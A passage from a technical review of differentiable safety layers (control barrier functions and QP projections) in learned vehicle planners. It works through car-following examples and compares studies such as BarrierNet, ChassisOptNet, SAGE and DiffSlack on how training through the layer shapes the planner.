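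More data may not settle the matter if the gain p can vary freely with the situation, as it can in BarrierNet. When the constraint is active, the margin b shrinks at exactly pb metres per second, so the network can copy an expert by setting p to the rate at which the expert let the margin shrink, divided by the margin. In the example, the expert's braking lets the margin shrink at 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 m/s, which gives a gain of 3.2/4 = 0.8. If the gap were 46 metres and the expert coasted, the margin would be 10 metres and shrink at 5 m/s, which gives a gain of 0.5. With these gains, a planner that proposed full throttle in both situations would still match the expert.

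Requiring positive gains narrows the choice, because the layer then cannot reproduce an expert who widens the margin, which here means braking harder than 2.78 m/s². The proposal has to supply those commands. Keeping the gain the same everywhere narrows the choice further. With p = 0.8 at 46 metres, the layer would allow acceleration of up to 1.67 m/s², so only a proposal of 0 would match the coasting expert. Even then, the data determine the proposal only where the expert drives inside the limit.

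### Other routes to the proposal

In most designs, unlike in this example, the same early layers feed both the proposal and the gain. Xiong and colleagues compute one set of features from the vehicle's observations and derive both the steering proposals and the safety parameters from it. A gradient that enters through the gain changes those features and, as a side effect, moves the proposal in a direction that the loss does not determine. Suppose a single feature with the value 1 serves as both gain and proposal. Lowering it to 0.8 to fit the expert also lowers the proposal to 0.8. If the proposal were instead 2 minus the feature, the same change would raise it to 1.2.

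Sharing features also makes the gains hard to freeze. Xiong and colleagues' reference configuration freezes the output layer for the safety parameters but keeps training the shared features, so the gains can still change unless that layer's output doesn't depend on its inputs.

Designers can avoid the problem by comparing the nominal command directly with the expert's. In the car example, the gradient on the proposal is then 2 for any gain. Xiong and colleagues train their planner this way for 160 epochs without the layer, then for 340 more with it. Their reference configuration gives zero weight to imitation of the projected commands, so the only loss that sends gradients through their QPs is a penalty on relaxing the constraints. Their planner therefore learns the expert's steering directly, and its performance is weak evidence about what gradients through a projection can teach.

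Where the constraint is inactive, as in most ordinary driving, the planner learns as if there were no layer. A network that learns to ease off at 46 metres may also do so at 40. But the gradient from the executed command can also push a proposal over the limit, and it cannot bring it back. Suppose the planner proposes an acceleration of −0.8 m/s², the limit is −0.56 and the expert chose −0.2. Training raises the proposal until it passes −0.56, where its gradient vanishes. If updates from other situations later push the proposal further past the limit, this situation provides no gradient to counter them.

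Corrections can also affect earlier proposals if training includes the car's motion over time. Xiong and colleagues link ten QPs through the vehicle's predicted motion, so each executed command changes the next constraint. Suppose the following car has a gain of 2 and an update every tenth of a second. Its limit is 1.67 m/s², and the layer passes on a proposal of 1 m/s² unchanged. At the next update, the limit is 0.85 m/s² and the same proposal is too high. If the first proposal had been 1 m/s² lower, the second limit would have been about 0.26 m/s² higher. An error in the second command therefore produces a gradient on the first proposal, and the planner can learn to brake before the layer forces it to. The gradient reaches the first proposal only if the layer passes on at least part of any change in that proposal.

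### Reinforcement learning without the layer's derivative

Many reinforcement learning algorithms draw each proposal at random from a distribution that the planner outputs, then make the proposals that earned more reward than expected more likely. Gros and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this method gives an unbiased gradient for the executed behaviour without differentiating the safety layer. The algorithm must use the probability of the original proposal and combine it with an estimate of how good the corrected command was.

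Suppose the planner samples its acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of +1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and braking at 1 m/s² earns the most reward. All samples above −0.56 m/s² lead to the same braking and the same reward. About 6 per cent of samples fall below −0.56 m/s², and most of those earn more, so training lowers the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², only about one sample in a thousand would be low enough to show that harder braking earns more.

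The effect reverses when the best safe command lies on the limit, as it often does if the planner is rewarded for speed. Only samples below −0.56 now lose reward. Expected reward keeps rising as the mean moves up, because the layer removes more of the random variation. Without an additional penalty, training moves the proposals further into the unsafe region.

Algorithms with deterministic policies instead follow the slope of a critic, a network that predicts future reward from the state and the command. If engineers treat the safety layer as part of the environment, the critic takes the proposed command as input, and an accurate critic is flat in the normal direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. If the layer is part of the policy, the critic takes the executed command and keeps its slope, but the layer's Jacobian then removes the normal part of that slope. The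 researchers illustrated both cases with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, applying 50 updates to a single command. The version without a safety layer reached the best command, which was safe, but neither version with the layer did.

A badly fitted critic may keep some slope by accident, but an exact projection always removes the normal part of the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues' wider experiments agreed with this analysis. Without remedies, action aliasing did more harm when they differentiated through the layer. They also proved that for some algorithms that use random proposals and learn only the value of states, differentiating through the layer gives the same updates as not doing so.

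Without the Jacobian, the gradient at the executed command would pass straight to the proposal. In the car example, this would move the proposal from +1 down to −1. Gros and colleagues advise against leaving the Jacobian out because doing so generally biases the gradient of the executed behaviour. If reward still increases at the limit, for example, each update moves the proposal further out, and it never settles. They aim to make the executed commands optimal, and for that purpose a zero gradient is correct because a small change in the proposal has no effect.

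Gros and colleagues found a different difficulty in Q-learning, where the algorithm estimates the long-run cost of every command and picks the one with the lowest cost. The allowed command nearest to that choice may not be the lowest-cost allowed command. In the two-command example, suppose deviations from 1 in acceleration cost four times as much as deviations in steering. The plain projection sets both to 0, at a cost of 5, while an acceleration of 0.6 and a steering of −0.6 would cost 3.2. They recommend searching directly for the lowest-cost command among the allowed ones. Such a system no longer has a separate nominal command that could be safe or unsafe.

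### Losses that supply the missing direction

One remedy is a loss on the correction, such as half the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands. Its gradient with respect to the proposed command is the correction itself, which points along the constraint normal and so restores the gradient component that the projection removed. For the car, this gradient starts at 1.56 and falls to zero as the proposed command drops to −0.56. Because the loss rewards agreement with the layer, on its own it teaches the planner to brake only as hard as the limit requires, even where an expert would brake harder.

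With a trainable gain, loosening the layer also reduces the correction. If engineers add this loss to the imitation loss with equal weight, the first step in the car example lowers the proposal but raises the gain. With small steps, the gain climbs to about 1.2 before it falls back to 0.8, while the proposal approaches −1. The combined loss resolves the ambiguity in the proposal, since only −1 brings it to zero, but the gain can still take any value from 0.8 upward.

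In reinforcement learning, designers usually subtract the penalty from the reward, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. The critic then counts future corrections as well as the present one, which gives the planner an incentive to keep a longer gap so the layer has less to correct later. A loss on the present correction gives no such incentive. Markgraf and colleagues therefore proposed a second critic that predicts future penalties, for use when the layer is part of the policy. Subtracting the penalty from the reward does not help in that case, because the Jacobian still removes the normal part of the gradient. A penalty in the reward also changes which behaviour is optimal, so a large one can make the car more cautious than the constraints require.

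Another remedy, used by Xiong and colleagues, is to treat the layer's corrected command as a fixed target and pull the nominal steering towards it. For a plain projection, the gradient on the proposal is the same as for the correction loss, but training cannot reduce the loss by loosening the layer because no gradient passes through the target. They apply this loss only to risky proposals and give its two parts weights of 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 1 and 2 for direct imitation, so the planner will mostly follow the expert where the expert and the layer disagree.

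The projection moves an unsafe command only as far as the constraint limit, so the corrected command has no margin. A planner that copied such commands with small errors in both directions would still violate the constraint about half the time, although the violations would need only tiny corrections. It would look like a poor learner if judged only by how often its proposals violate the constraint.

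The table compares these losses in the car example, with the gain fixed at 1 and half the squared error throughout. Its last row uses a softened version of the layer that Li and colleagues developed.

| What the loss compares | Gradient on a proposal of +1 | Where the proposal ends |
|---|---|---|
| Executed command and expert, exact layer | 0 | +1 |
| Nominal command and expert | 2.00 | −1 |
| Nominal and executed command | 1.56 | −0.56 |
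| Nominal command and fixed copy of the executed one | 1.56 | −0.56 |
| Output of the softened layer (κ = 9) and expert | 0.06 | −1 |

### A softened layer for training

Li and colleagues keep the exact QP for execution in SAGE, but give the planner a different map to learn through. Instead of forbidding violations, the map charges for them. For a proposal a, it finds the command u that minimizes

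½‖u − a‖² + (κ/2) × (sum of squared violations)

where κ is a finite penalty coefficient. With one active constraint, scaled so that its row in G has length 1, the minimum lies beyond the limit by 1/(1 + κ) of the proposal's excess. The car's proposal of +1 exceeds the limit by 1.56. With κ = 9, the map returns −0.40, which is 0.16 beyond the limit. The Jacobian for the active rows is

(I + κGᵀG)⁻¹

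It multiplies the normal gradient by 1/(1 + κ), here 0.1, and leaves the tangential gradient unchanged. In the two-command example, with the same loss gradient of 0.5 and −0.1, the planner would receive 0.32 and −0.28, so the two proposals would slowly move back towards the limit. These formulas describe the exact minimum. Li and colleagues approximate it with a fixed number of Newton iterations and do not assume that the result satisfies the formulas exactly.

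SAGE draws proposals from a distribution centred on the map's output, then corrects them with the exact QP. This gives the algorithm more useful proposals as well as a gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the centre from +1 to −0.40 raises the share of proposals below the car's limit from about 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent.

The map does not penalize the planner for relying on the layer. It passes on a weakened form of the task's gradient, which can point away from safety if reward increases towards the limit. Li and colleagues also change κ during training to reduce the remaining violation. Raising κ from 1 to 99, for instance, would cut the normal gradient from a half to a hundredth. At deployment they remove the map and send the planner's raw commands to the exact QP, which would need to make larger corrections if the planner had come to rely on the map.

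This map would not be enough for a driving layer with a trainable gain. With κ = 9, the output changes by 2.0 per unit of gain but only by 0.1 per unit of proposal. If training starts from a proposal of +1 and a gain of 1, it fits the expert by lowering the gain to 0.70, while the proposal falls only from 1 to 0.985. With the exact layer restored, the car would brake at 1.22 m/s² instead of the expert's 1 m/s². Fixing the gain or adding a direct loss on the proposal would avoid this.

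### The theorem on optimal learning under a filter

The guarantee that Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 may not remove these concerns, because it applies to a perfect filter, which alters a command only if the command might take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can be kept safe indefinitely. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and doesn't change over time, that every training episode starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules governing rewards and the system's dynamics are fixed. It also requires technical conditions on the spaces and functions involved.

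Oh and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

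The proof of optimality uses the fact that the filter can output every safe command and no unsafe ones, since it leaves safe proposals unchanged and makes unsafe ones safe. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered environment is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe command in the original one. Both problems have the same Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the best available command and the value of the next state. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are the same in both problems.

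The driving layers described so far meet these assumptions only in part. With a gain of 1, the barrier layer makes the following car brake while 4 metres of margin remain, although coasting for a moment would still be safe. Because it alters safe commands, it isn't a perfect filter. A gain that changes during training also breaks the assumption of a fixed filter. In their experiments, Oh and colleagues had to approximate a perfect filter with neural networks. One version, which simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each command, had no safety violations in five training runs on each of two simulated tasks. Another version, which needed less computation because it relied on a learned estimate of safety, had some violations.

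The theorem carries over whatever convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, such as that of tabular Q-learning, which tries every command in every state. A planner that follows local gradients has no such guarantee and can stop at a proposal where the gradient is zero, so the theorem is also consistent with the stalled updates that Markgraf and colleagues observed.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee for a less permissive layer. They first train a backup policy that brings the system to a small region known to be safe. They then train the main policy through a projection layer that allows only commands that keep this backup available. The backup's command always satisfies the constraints, so the layer cannot become infeasible if its model is exact and the system starts in a state from which the backup works. An optimal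 solution to their training problem is the best policy that the backup can certify, which may be worse than the best safe policy. They also show that the network with the layer attached can approximate any policy that satisfies the constraints, but this doesn't show that training through an exact projection will find safe raw outputs.

None of these guarantees covers the planner alone, because a proposal affects the reward only through the command the filter outputs. Replacing some of an optimal planner's proposals with others that the filter maps to the same commands leaves the reward unchanged in every state, so the new planner is also optimal.

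A filter could answer every unsafe proposal with full braking and still meet the definition of a perfect filter, which does not require the nearest safe command. If braking at 0.56 m/s² were the best safe command for the following car, a planner that proposed accelerating at 1 m/s² would then lose time and comfort, while one that proposed the best command would not, so reward alone would favour the safe proposal. The experimental filters of Oh and colleagues worked similarly, replacing rejected commands with those of a fallback policy. A layer that makes the smallest correction gives a smoother drive but removes the penalty for an unsafe proposal.

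## Simulated driving with known vehicle states

In simulation, researchers can give the safety layer the vehicle's true position and speed, so a misread camera image cannot cause a violation. The remaining possible causes are the planner, the layer's settings, its model of the vehicle and the time between its updates. Most comparisons of this kind measure how well the planner and layer drive together.

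### BarrierNet's merging and robot tests

Xiao and colleagues tested BarrierNet in 2021 on a simulated junction where two single-lane roads merge. A coordinator keeps the automated vehicles in their order of arrival and sends each one the positions and speeds of its neighbours. Each vehicle has to save time and energy while staying at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead in its lane. The researchers compared BarrierNet with a plain network without the BarrierNet layer and looked at 10 trained models.

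The training labels came from two experts. One was an optimal controller that took about 30 seconds to compute. Its headway reached the 1.8-second limit after about six seconds and then stayed there. When BarrierNets were trained on these labels, their headway dipped slightly below the limit, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to inter-sampling effects, but it stayed close to the limit for all 10 models. The plain network's headway varied between trained models and sometimes fell below the limit. The other expert was a controller that was faster to compute, combining an optimal plan with CBF constraints and keeping some distance from the limit. With its labels, all 10 BarrierNets kept a safe headway, while the plain network could still violate the limit. Xiao and colleagues show these results as curves and give no violation rates.

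The planner could learn very little from the optimal controller's labels once the controller had reached the distance limit, where the spare distance b stays at zero. The gain then has no effect, and the layer caps acceleration at (v₀ − v)/1.8, which is exactly the controller's acceleration. The layer therefore outputs the same acceleration as the controller for any proposal above the cap, including full throttle.

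Xiao and colleagues also found that the gain fell when the barrier condition became active. They present this as evidence that BarrierNet adapts to its surroundings. But one would expect the same drop if training had matched the expert's braking by tightening the layer without changing the proposal. They plot the gains and the executed commands but not the proposals, so either explanation is possible.

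In another test, a wheeled robot drove around a circular obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. The training data contained 100 trajectories to different destinations. Xiao and colleagues compared BarrierNet with a plain network and with an earlier model that they describe as equivalent to a fixed CBF filter. When the obstacle was the same size as in training, only the plain network collided. BarrierNet stayed close to the expert's path, while the earlier model's commands changed abruptly near the obstacle and it took a wider path.

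The expert in this test was also a CBF controller. A fixed filter with the expert's gains would have passed the expert's commands unchanged, so the wider path probably reflects stricter gains. Xiao and colleagues similarly suggest that the fixed filter's constraint became active too early. The result is a good reason to fit gains to data, but it doesn't show whether the network in front of the layer had learned to avoid the obstacle.

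### ChassisOptNet: steering near the limit of grip

Xiong and colleagues published a more detailed comparison in October 2026. Their system, ChassisOptNet, steers the front and rear wheels of a simulated car while a separate controller holds the speed. Each of its ten linked QPs corrects one pair of steering angles, using a simple model's prediction of the car's sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). Only the first corrected pair is applied to the wheels.

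Each QP limits steering, tyre forces and handling. The steering limits cover the angles and how quickly they may change. The tyre limits account for braking and cornering sharing the same grip. With a friction reserve of 0.15, a tyre that is neither braking nor driving the car may use 92 per cent of its grip for cornering. If braking takes 60 per cent, cornering may take 70 per cent. The handling limit applies to the yaw rate and the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Xiong and colleagues express each as a fraction of its maximum, and the two fractions may not add up to more than one. A car at 60 per cent of its sideslip limit may therefore use only 40 per cent of its yaw-rate limit. CBFs turn this rule into limits on steering.

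The tyre and handling limits are soft. Slack variables in the QP measure how far the solution exceeds each limit, and the objective includes 10,000 times their squares. The QP is always feasible, because the car can hold its previous steering angles and the slack variables can account for any violation of the limits. However, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out a strict safety guarantee, since a solved QP no longer implies that the barrier condition holds. In a J-turn on a slippery road, their car completed the manoeuvre but temporarily crossed the handling boundary.

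The layer's physics is approximate too. It assumes that a tyre's sideways force grows in proportion to its slip angle, while CarSim, the commercial simulator that supplied the car's actual motion, models how real tyres saturate. If braking has already used up a tyre's permitted grip, the software still counts 1 per cent as available for cornering to avoid a numerical failure, though the tyre may not have that grip.

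The expert was a predictive controller that planned one second ahead. It supplied 181 successful trajectories from seven families of paths, including lane changes, slaloms and J-turns, at 30–60 km/h and with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. Xiong and colleagues used three quarters of the trajectories for training and the rest for validation, keeping each trajectory whole so that nearly identical moments from one run could not end up in both sets.

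The first training stage used imitation without the layer. The second stage turned the layer on, kept the imitation loss, and added losses for risky steering, poor tracking in sharp bends, and slack.

On unfamiliar paths, ChassisOptNet's mean lateral error was 0.020 metres, compared with 0.036 for a predictive controller. On roads with friction of 0.3–0.5, the errors were 0.023 and 0.045 metres. At 65–80 km/h, a simple linear controller had the lowest mean error, at 0.040 metres against ChassisOptNet's 0.044. ChassisOptNet's tracking gains over the predictive controller came with more sliding. At 65–80 km/h, its mean sideslip angle was 1.5 degrees, about five times the predictive controller's, though Xiong and colleagues note that more sideslip is not necessarily unsafe.

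The ablation study, which tested the system with parts removed, is more directly relevant to joint training. It used single and double lane changes at 80–90 km/h, faster than anything in the training data.

| Version | Maximum lateral error | Mean lateral error | Maximum sideslip | Maximum yaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.46 m | 0.115 m | 8.0° | 23.6°/s |
| Planner with fixed, non-differentiable filter | Over 3 m; failed | – | – | – |
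| Planner with differentiable layer, no joint training | 1.87 m | 0.498 m | 9.5° | 14.1°/s |
| Full method | 0.34 m | 0.101 m | 8.6° | 25.7°/s |

Adding a layer to a planner that had trained without one made the tracking much worse. The maximum yaw rate also dropped, so the layer may have kept the car from turning as sharply as the lane changes required. With the full method, the car tracked the path better than with the planner alone, and its yaw rate peaked at almost twice the earlier value. A car cornering steadily at 80 km/h cannot exceed about 25°/s even with a friction coefficient of 1.0, so the car was using nearly all the available grip or briefly rotating faster than its path curved.

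This improvement could have come from a planner that learned to approach the limits more smoothly or from a layer that became more permissive. The ablation results include no data on violations of the tyre or handling limits, so the better tracking might have come with some loss of safety.

A QP returns the same command whether or not the software can differentiate it, so differentiability cannot explain why one of the two versions with an added layer finished the lane changes and the other failed. The fixed filter used a barrier gain of 5 and a friction reserve of 0.15, and the other layer presumably took different values from the network. If so, the failure is evidence against one choice of settings but little evidence against post-hoc filters in general. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test on a simple system in which a filter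 built without joint training stayed safe and within its input limits in every episode, although it reached the goal in only 71 per cent.

### What "joint" meant in ChassisOptNet

In ChassisOptNet's reference configuration, almost all of the training signal reached the planner without passing through the QPs. Only the slack penalty sent gradients through them. Errors in the executed steering did not, although the phrase "joint training" suggests they would. The layer's output also served as a fixed target for risky proposals, but a non-differentiable filter would have supplied the same targets.

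The risk losses bypassed the safety layer and applied directly to the planner's proposed steering. Xiong and colleagues ran that steering through the vehicle model and penalized it if the predicted sideslip, yaw rate or tyre use went too far beyond the expert's. These losses could therefore train the planner to stay within the limits without the QPs.

The slack penalty had a weight of 10⁻⁷, compared with 1 and 2 for the imitation losses. The penalty may not have been negligible despite its small weight, because the losses have different units. In the published equations, tyre slack is a force in newtons. A slack of 1,000 N on one tyre throughout the ten steps would add 0.0125 to the loss, while a front-wheel steering error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) over the same steps would add about 0.004.

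Even so, the planner could learn from such a penalty only indirectly. If a steering limit forces the layer to use slack, changing the proposal at that step has no effect, so the gradient has to reach earlier proposals through the predicted motion of the car. If no steering limit is in the way, the QP adjusts the steering to avoid almost all slack, because it penalizes slack heavily, and little is left to learn from. Xiong and colleagues do not report how much slack occurred in training, so the size of this contribution is unknown.

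Several things could therefore explain the fall in maximum lateral error from 1.87 to 0.34 metres. The second stage gave the planner 340 more epochs of imitation. It also added the risk losses, the targets from the layer and the gradient from the slack penalty, and it may have changed the layer's settings through the features that the planner and those settings share. Isolating the effect of the gradient through the QPs would require repeating the second stage without the slack penalty but otherwise unchanged. A second stage with the same imitation and risk losses but no layer would show how much the layer contributed.

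Xiong and colleagues also do not say whether the planner alone went through the second stage of training. If it had only the first, some of its 0.12-metre disadvantage may come from shorter training. A difference of that size could also be partly chance, since they give one result per version, without the spread across repeated training runs. The jump from 1.87 metres is harder to attribute to chance.

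### Correcting a whole path

A safety layer can also correct a planned path before the car starts to follow it. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) trains a network to plan paths around eight randomly placed obstacles, whose positions the network receives as input. The constraints limit the distance between neighbouring points on the path, prevent the path from bending more tightly than the car can steer, and keep the car's body clear of the obstacles. They are nonlinear, so a single QP cannot enforce them exactly.

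Their layer uses a Newton-type method, which replaces the constraints with linear approximations and improves the solution step by step. Write each constraint as g(p) ≤ 0, where p is the path. The network outputs p together with a number s for each constraint, and the layer searches for values that satisfy

g(p) + s² = 0

Because s² cannot be negative, every exact solution satisfies the constraint. Wang and colleagues call s a slack variable, but s² measures how far the path stays inside a limit, whereas the slack in ChassisOptNet measured how far the car went beyond one.

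Collect the path and all the slack variables in a vector y, and the left-hand sides of the equations in a vector h. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to y, each iteration computes

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹h

This is the smallest change in y that would solve the equations if they were linear. The layer repeats this update until every entry of h is smaller than 0.001 or it has done 50 iterations.

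Suppose a number must not exceed 1, and the network outputs 1.2 with s = 0.2. Then h is 1.2 − 1 + 0.04 = 0.24. The first iteration reduces the number to 0.993 and the second to 0.987, where h is practically zero. The result is slightly below the limit, whereas an exact projection would have stopped at 1.

The layer may also change an output that was already safe. If the network outputs 0.5 with s = 0.5, then s² is 0.25, which is less than the true margin of 0.5, and the iterations move the output to about 0.62. Measuring internalization here would therefore require checking the raw path against the constraints rather than relying on the size of the correction.

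The cap of 50 iterations keeps the computing time predictable, at 94 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. But the layer can reach the cap before it finds a valid path, so its constraints are "hard" only when the iterations converge.

Wang and colleagues trained the network without an expert. For each map, they found a route with a shortest-path algorithm and built a guidance field with low values along that route and high values inside obstacles. The network learned to place its path where the field was low. They trained it for 400 epochs without the layer, using a penalty for breaking constraints. For another 40 epochs, the layer corrected each path, and the loss combined the field's values along the corrected path with the squared size of the correction. The correction term directly trained the planner to need less correction, separate from any gradient that passed through the layer.

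In 20,000 test scenarios, the full system found a collision-free path to the goal in 88.75 per cent of cases. A network with penalties but no projection layer did so in 55.22 per cent. Hybrid A*, a conventional search algorithm, reached 98.80 per cent but took over 12 seconds per path. Wang and colleagues also had a controller follow the paths in CARLA, a driving simulator. Across 2,000 scenarios, the full system succeeded in 80.4 per cent and the network without the layer in 41.7 per cent. The controller followed both sets of paths about equally closely, with typical errors of 0.20 and 0.19 metres, so the advantage came from where the paths led rather than how easy they were to drive.

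Their ablations varied the iteration cap, the penalty weight and the guidance field:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At most 20 iterations | 87.01% |
| At most 50 iterations | 88.75% |
| At most 100 iterations | 89.84% |
| No projection layer, penalty weight 0.5 | 48.82% |
| No projection layer, penalty weight 1.2 | 55.22% |
| No projection layer, penalty weight 1.5 | 0% |
| No projection layer, straight-line distance instead of guidance field | 0% |

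Doubling the cap from 50 to 100 gained only about one percentage point, so most of the remaining failures probably had another cause. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the network's paths became so cautious that they stopped after about 14 metres. The last row changes two things at once, since Wang and colleagues also left out the projection layer because it could not converge from the poor paths this network produced.

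That failure shows that a Newton-type layer needs a planner that is already roughly right, whereas a QP for a single acceleration can correct any proposal. The planner has to learn something about the constraints first, and here it did so through the penalties in the first stage. The rise from 55 to 89 per cent combines the layer's corrections with 40 epochs of further training. It is unclear how much each contributed, because no version added the layer to the first-stage network without training the network further.

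### A successor with stronger comparisons

In June 2026 the same researchers published an improved version, *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026). *DiffSlack* penalizes changes to the path more heavily than changes to the slack variables, with weights of 5 and 1. The layer therefore tends to correct a wrong estimate of the margin and leave the path closer to the network's proposal. A path has 40 points and 200 constraints.

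With the same network, inputs and guidance, DiffSlack succeeded in 93.80 per cent of scenarios, more than two other projection methods. ENFORCE, which uses a related Newton-type method but treats inequalities differently, reached 84.05 per cent. DC3, which reduces violations through repeated gradient steps, reached 86.44 per cent with 100 steps. This comparison is fairer than one against a network without any layer, because all three planners trained with a projection. It shows that the choice of projection matters.

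Another experiment compared projection with penalties as ways of handling constraints, under two kinds of supervision, expert paths and the coarser guidance field. Projection improved the success rate with both kinds of supervision and shrank the gap between them by about 83 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layer compensates for poor supervision. It may do so by helping the network learn, or it may only repair worse proposals, which would also shrink the gap.

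DiffSlack calls the layer's filtering of gradients "implicit constraint supervision". This filtering helps the executed path, but for the raw path it loses information, as any exact projection does. DiffSlack compensates for this by penalizing the size of the correction and violations by the raw path. Any internalization in DiffSlack could come from these penalties.

Wang and colleagues also had a real SUV follow eight of the planned paths around physical obstacles, with a mean lateral error of 4.6 centimetres. The test shows that a real car can drive such paths, but eight runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the planner would fail.

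### Barrier values as a reward

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used CBFs in training without putting a safety layer in the vehicle. They simulated small model cars at a four-way intersection, where each car knew the states of the others through communication. At every step, they checked the cars' commands against the barrier conditions. Only commands that violated the conditions were penalized, and the penalty grew with the violation up to a maximum. The planners were trained by reinforcement learning on this penalty and a reward for progress.

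Xu and Alrifaee measured how much a filter would have had to intervene by solving its optimization problem at each step and recording the correction, but executing the original command. Their measurements therefore cover the states that the planner reaches by itself, including dangerous ones that a working filter would have prevented. The intervention measure was 1.3 per cent for the best planner trained with barrier values, 1.9 per cent for the best one trained with penalties on short times to collision, and 10.0 per cent for the best one trained with penalties on short distances.

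The 1.9 per cent figure shows that a planner can come close to satisfying barrier conditions without having trained on them, if its reward discourages the same behaviour in another way. Low intervention after joint training with a safety layer would therefore not prove that the layer was the cause. Xu and Alrifaee did not train a planner behind a filter, so their results cannot settle which method a planner learns more from. They do show that the measurement needs only a log of the corrections and a simulator in which collisions do no harm.

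### The missing combination

One can train a planner with or without the safety layer and test it either way, which gives four combinations. The main comparisons cover only some of them.

| Study and measure | Trained without, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, merging headway | Sometimes below 1.8 s | Not tested | At least 1.8 s, apart from small dips | Not tested |
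| Xiong and colleagues, maximum lateral error | 0.46 m | 1.87 m | 0.34 m | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, success rate | 55.22% | Not tested | 88.75% | Not tested |

ChassisOptNet comes closest to reporting a full set of results. They support the claim that, if the layer will run in the car, training the planner with the layer included can avoid most of the tracking error the layer would otherwise cause. The study doesn't test the parts of the second training stage separately, so this benefit can only be attributed to the stage as a whole.

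ChassisOptNet's small lateral error with the safety layer on could have several explanations: the planner may have internalized the layer's limits, it may depend on the layer to enforce them, or the two may have adapted to each other. Running the fully trained planner without the layer would help to distinguish these explanations, but only if the researchers also recorded tyre forces and sideslip, because a car can follow a lane change to within 0.34 metres while breaking the limits that the layer was there to enforce.

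## Driving from camera images, in simulation and on the road

A barrier layer takes distances and speeds as inputs. In a camera-driven car, a network has to estimate these from images, so the layer enforces its constraint on estimates. If the estimated gap to the car ahead is always one metre too long, the layer can keep the estimated margin non-negative while the true gap settles a metre below the minimum. Joint training complicates this because the training signal can also change the estimates.

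### How training can shift a predicted distance

In the car-following example, the car drives at 20 m/s, its leader at 15 m/s, and the gap is 40 metres where the rule requires 36. With a barrier gain of 1, the layer limits acceleration to −0.56 m/s². Suppose the expert coasted, so the label is 0, and the planner proposes to accelerate. Small changes to the proposal do not affect the error. Raising the gain to 1.25 removes the error, because (−5 + 1.25 × 4)/1.8 = 0. The error also disappears if the gain stays at 1 and the network estimates a gap of 41 metres, because (−5 + 1 × 5)/1.8 = 0.

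Both solutions match the expert equally well, but only the first, the higher gain, is safe, because it only delays the braking. With the longer estimate, the layer in effect enforces a minimum of 35 metres instead of 36. The layer still calculates that the constraint is satisfied throughout, and an imitation loss on the executed command does not reveal the mistake.

As the car's safety margin shrinks, training corrects more of the error by changing the estimated gap and less by changing the gain. Increasing the estimated gap by one metre changes the acceleration limit by p/1.8, while increasing the gain by one unit changes it by b/1.8. With a margin b of 4 metres and a gain p of 1, a gradient step therefore changes the gain four times as much as the estimated gap, if both have the same learning rate. With half a metre of margin, it changes the estimated gap twice as much as the gain. If the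 expert brakes harder than the layer requires, training shortens the estimated gap, which is safer but still makes the estimate inaccurate.

Designers can counter this by also penalizing errors in the estimated distances during training. Suppose they fix the gain at 1 and minimize half the squared error in the command plus half the squared error in the gap. The estimate then settles at 40.24 metres instead of 41. With ten times the weight on the gap error, it settles at 40.03. If the gain is trainable, a gap of 40 metres and a gain of 1.25 bring both errors to zero, so the planner can match the expert without distorting the distance. This supervision requires true distances for every training image, which a simulator can supply. It does not prevent ordinary errors on unfamiliar images.

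### The first camera-driven BarrierNet

Xiao and colleagues used this kind of supervision in their 2022 study, the first test of BarrierNet on camera images. From the images, their system estimates the car's offset from the lane centre, its heading error, and an obstacle's distance along the road and offset from the lane centre. It also predicts the car's speed and steering angle, and uses their rates of change (acceleration and steering rate) as the nominal command, which the QP corrects.

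The training loss covers all eight quantities: the four positions and angles, the speed, the steering angle and the two executed commands. The losses on the executed commands send gradients through the QP, so this is fully joint training. The other losses train the network directly, without passing through the QP. Xiao and colleagues added them because the same image can occur at many speeds and steering angles, so the image alone does not determine the right acceleration. They judged that learning the commands without these losses would take a very large and varied data set.

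The direct losses also give the planner information that the QP's gradient removes. If the predicted speed matches the expert's at every moment, its rate of change matches the expert's acceleration, so the nominal command is correct too. The direct losses could therefore teach the planner to avoid obstacles by itself, even where the constraint was active. This signal may have been weak, however. The camera records 30 frames a second, so a speed error that changes by only 0.1 m/s between frames adds 3 m/s² to the nominal acceleration. Xiao and colleagues bounded these rates of change to stabilize training.

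Xiao and colleagues generated the training images with VISTA, a simulator that creates new driving scenes from real footage. They used about two hours of footage recorded in different seasons, weather and light. They placed the car and an obstacle car at random, and an optimal controller with access to the true positions steered the car past the obstacle while VISTA generated the camera images. The controller planned 20 steps ahead, which made it too slow to use in a car but practical offline. The final data set had about 400,000 images.

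The paper describes a single network with losses at several depths, but the instructions for the published code describe two networks, each with its own file of trained weights. One estimates the states, and the other contains the barrier layer. If Xiao and colleagues also trained the two networks separately, errors in the executed command could not have affected how the first network learned to estimate distances.

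### Crash rates with estimated and true positions

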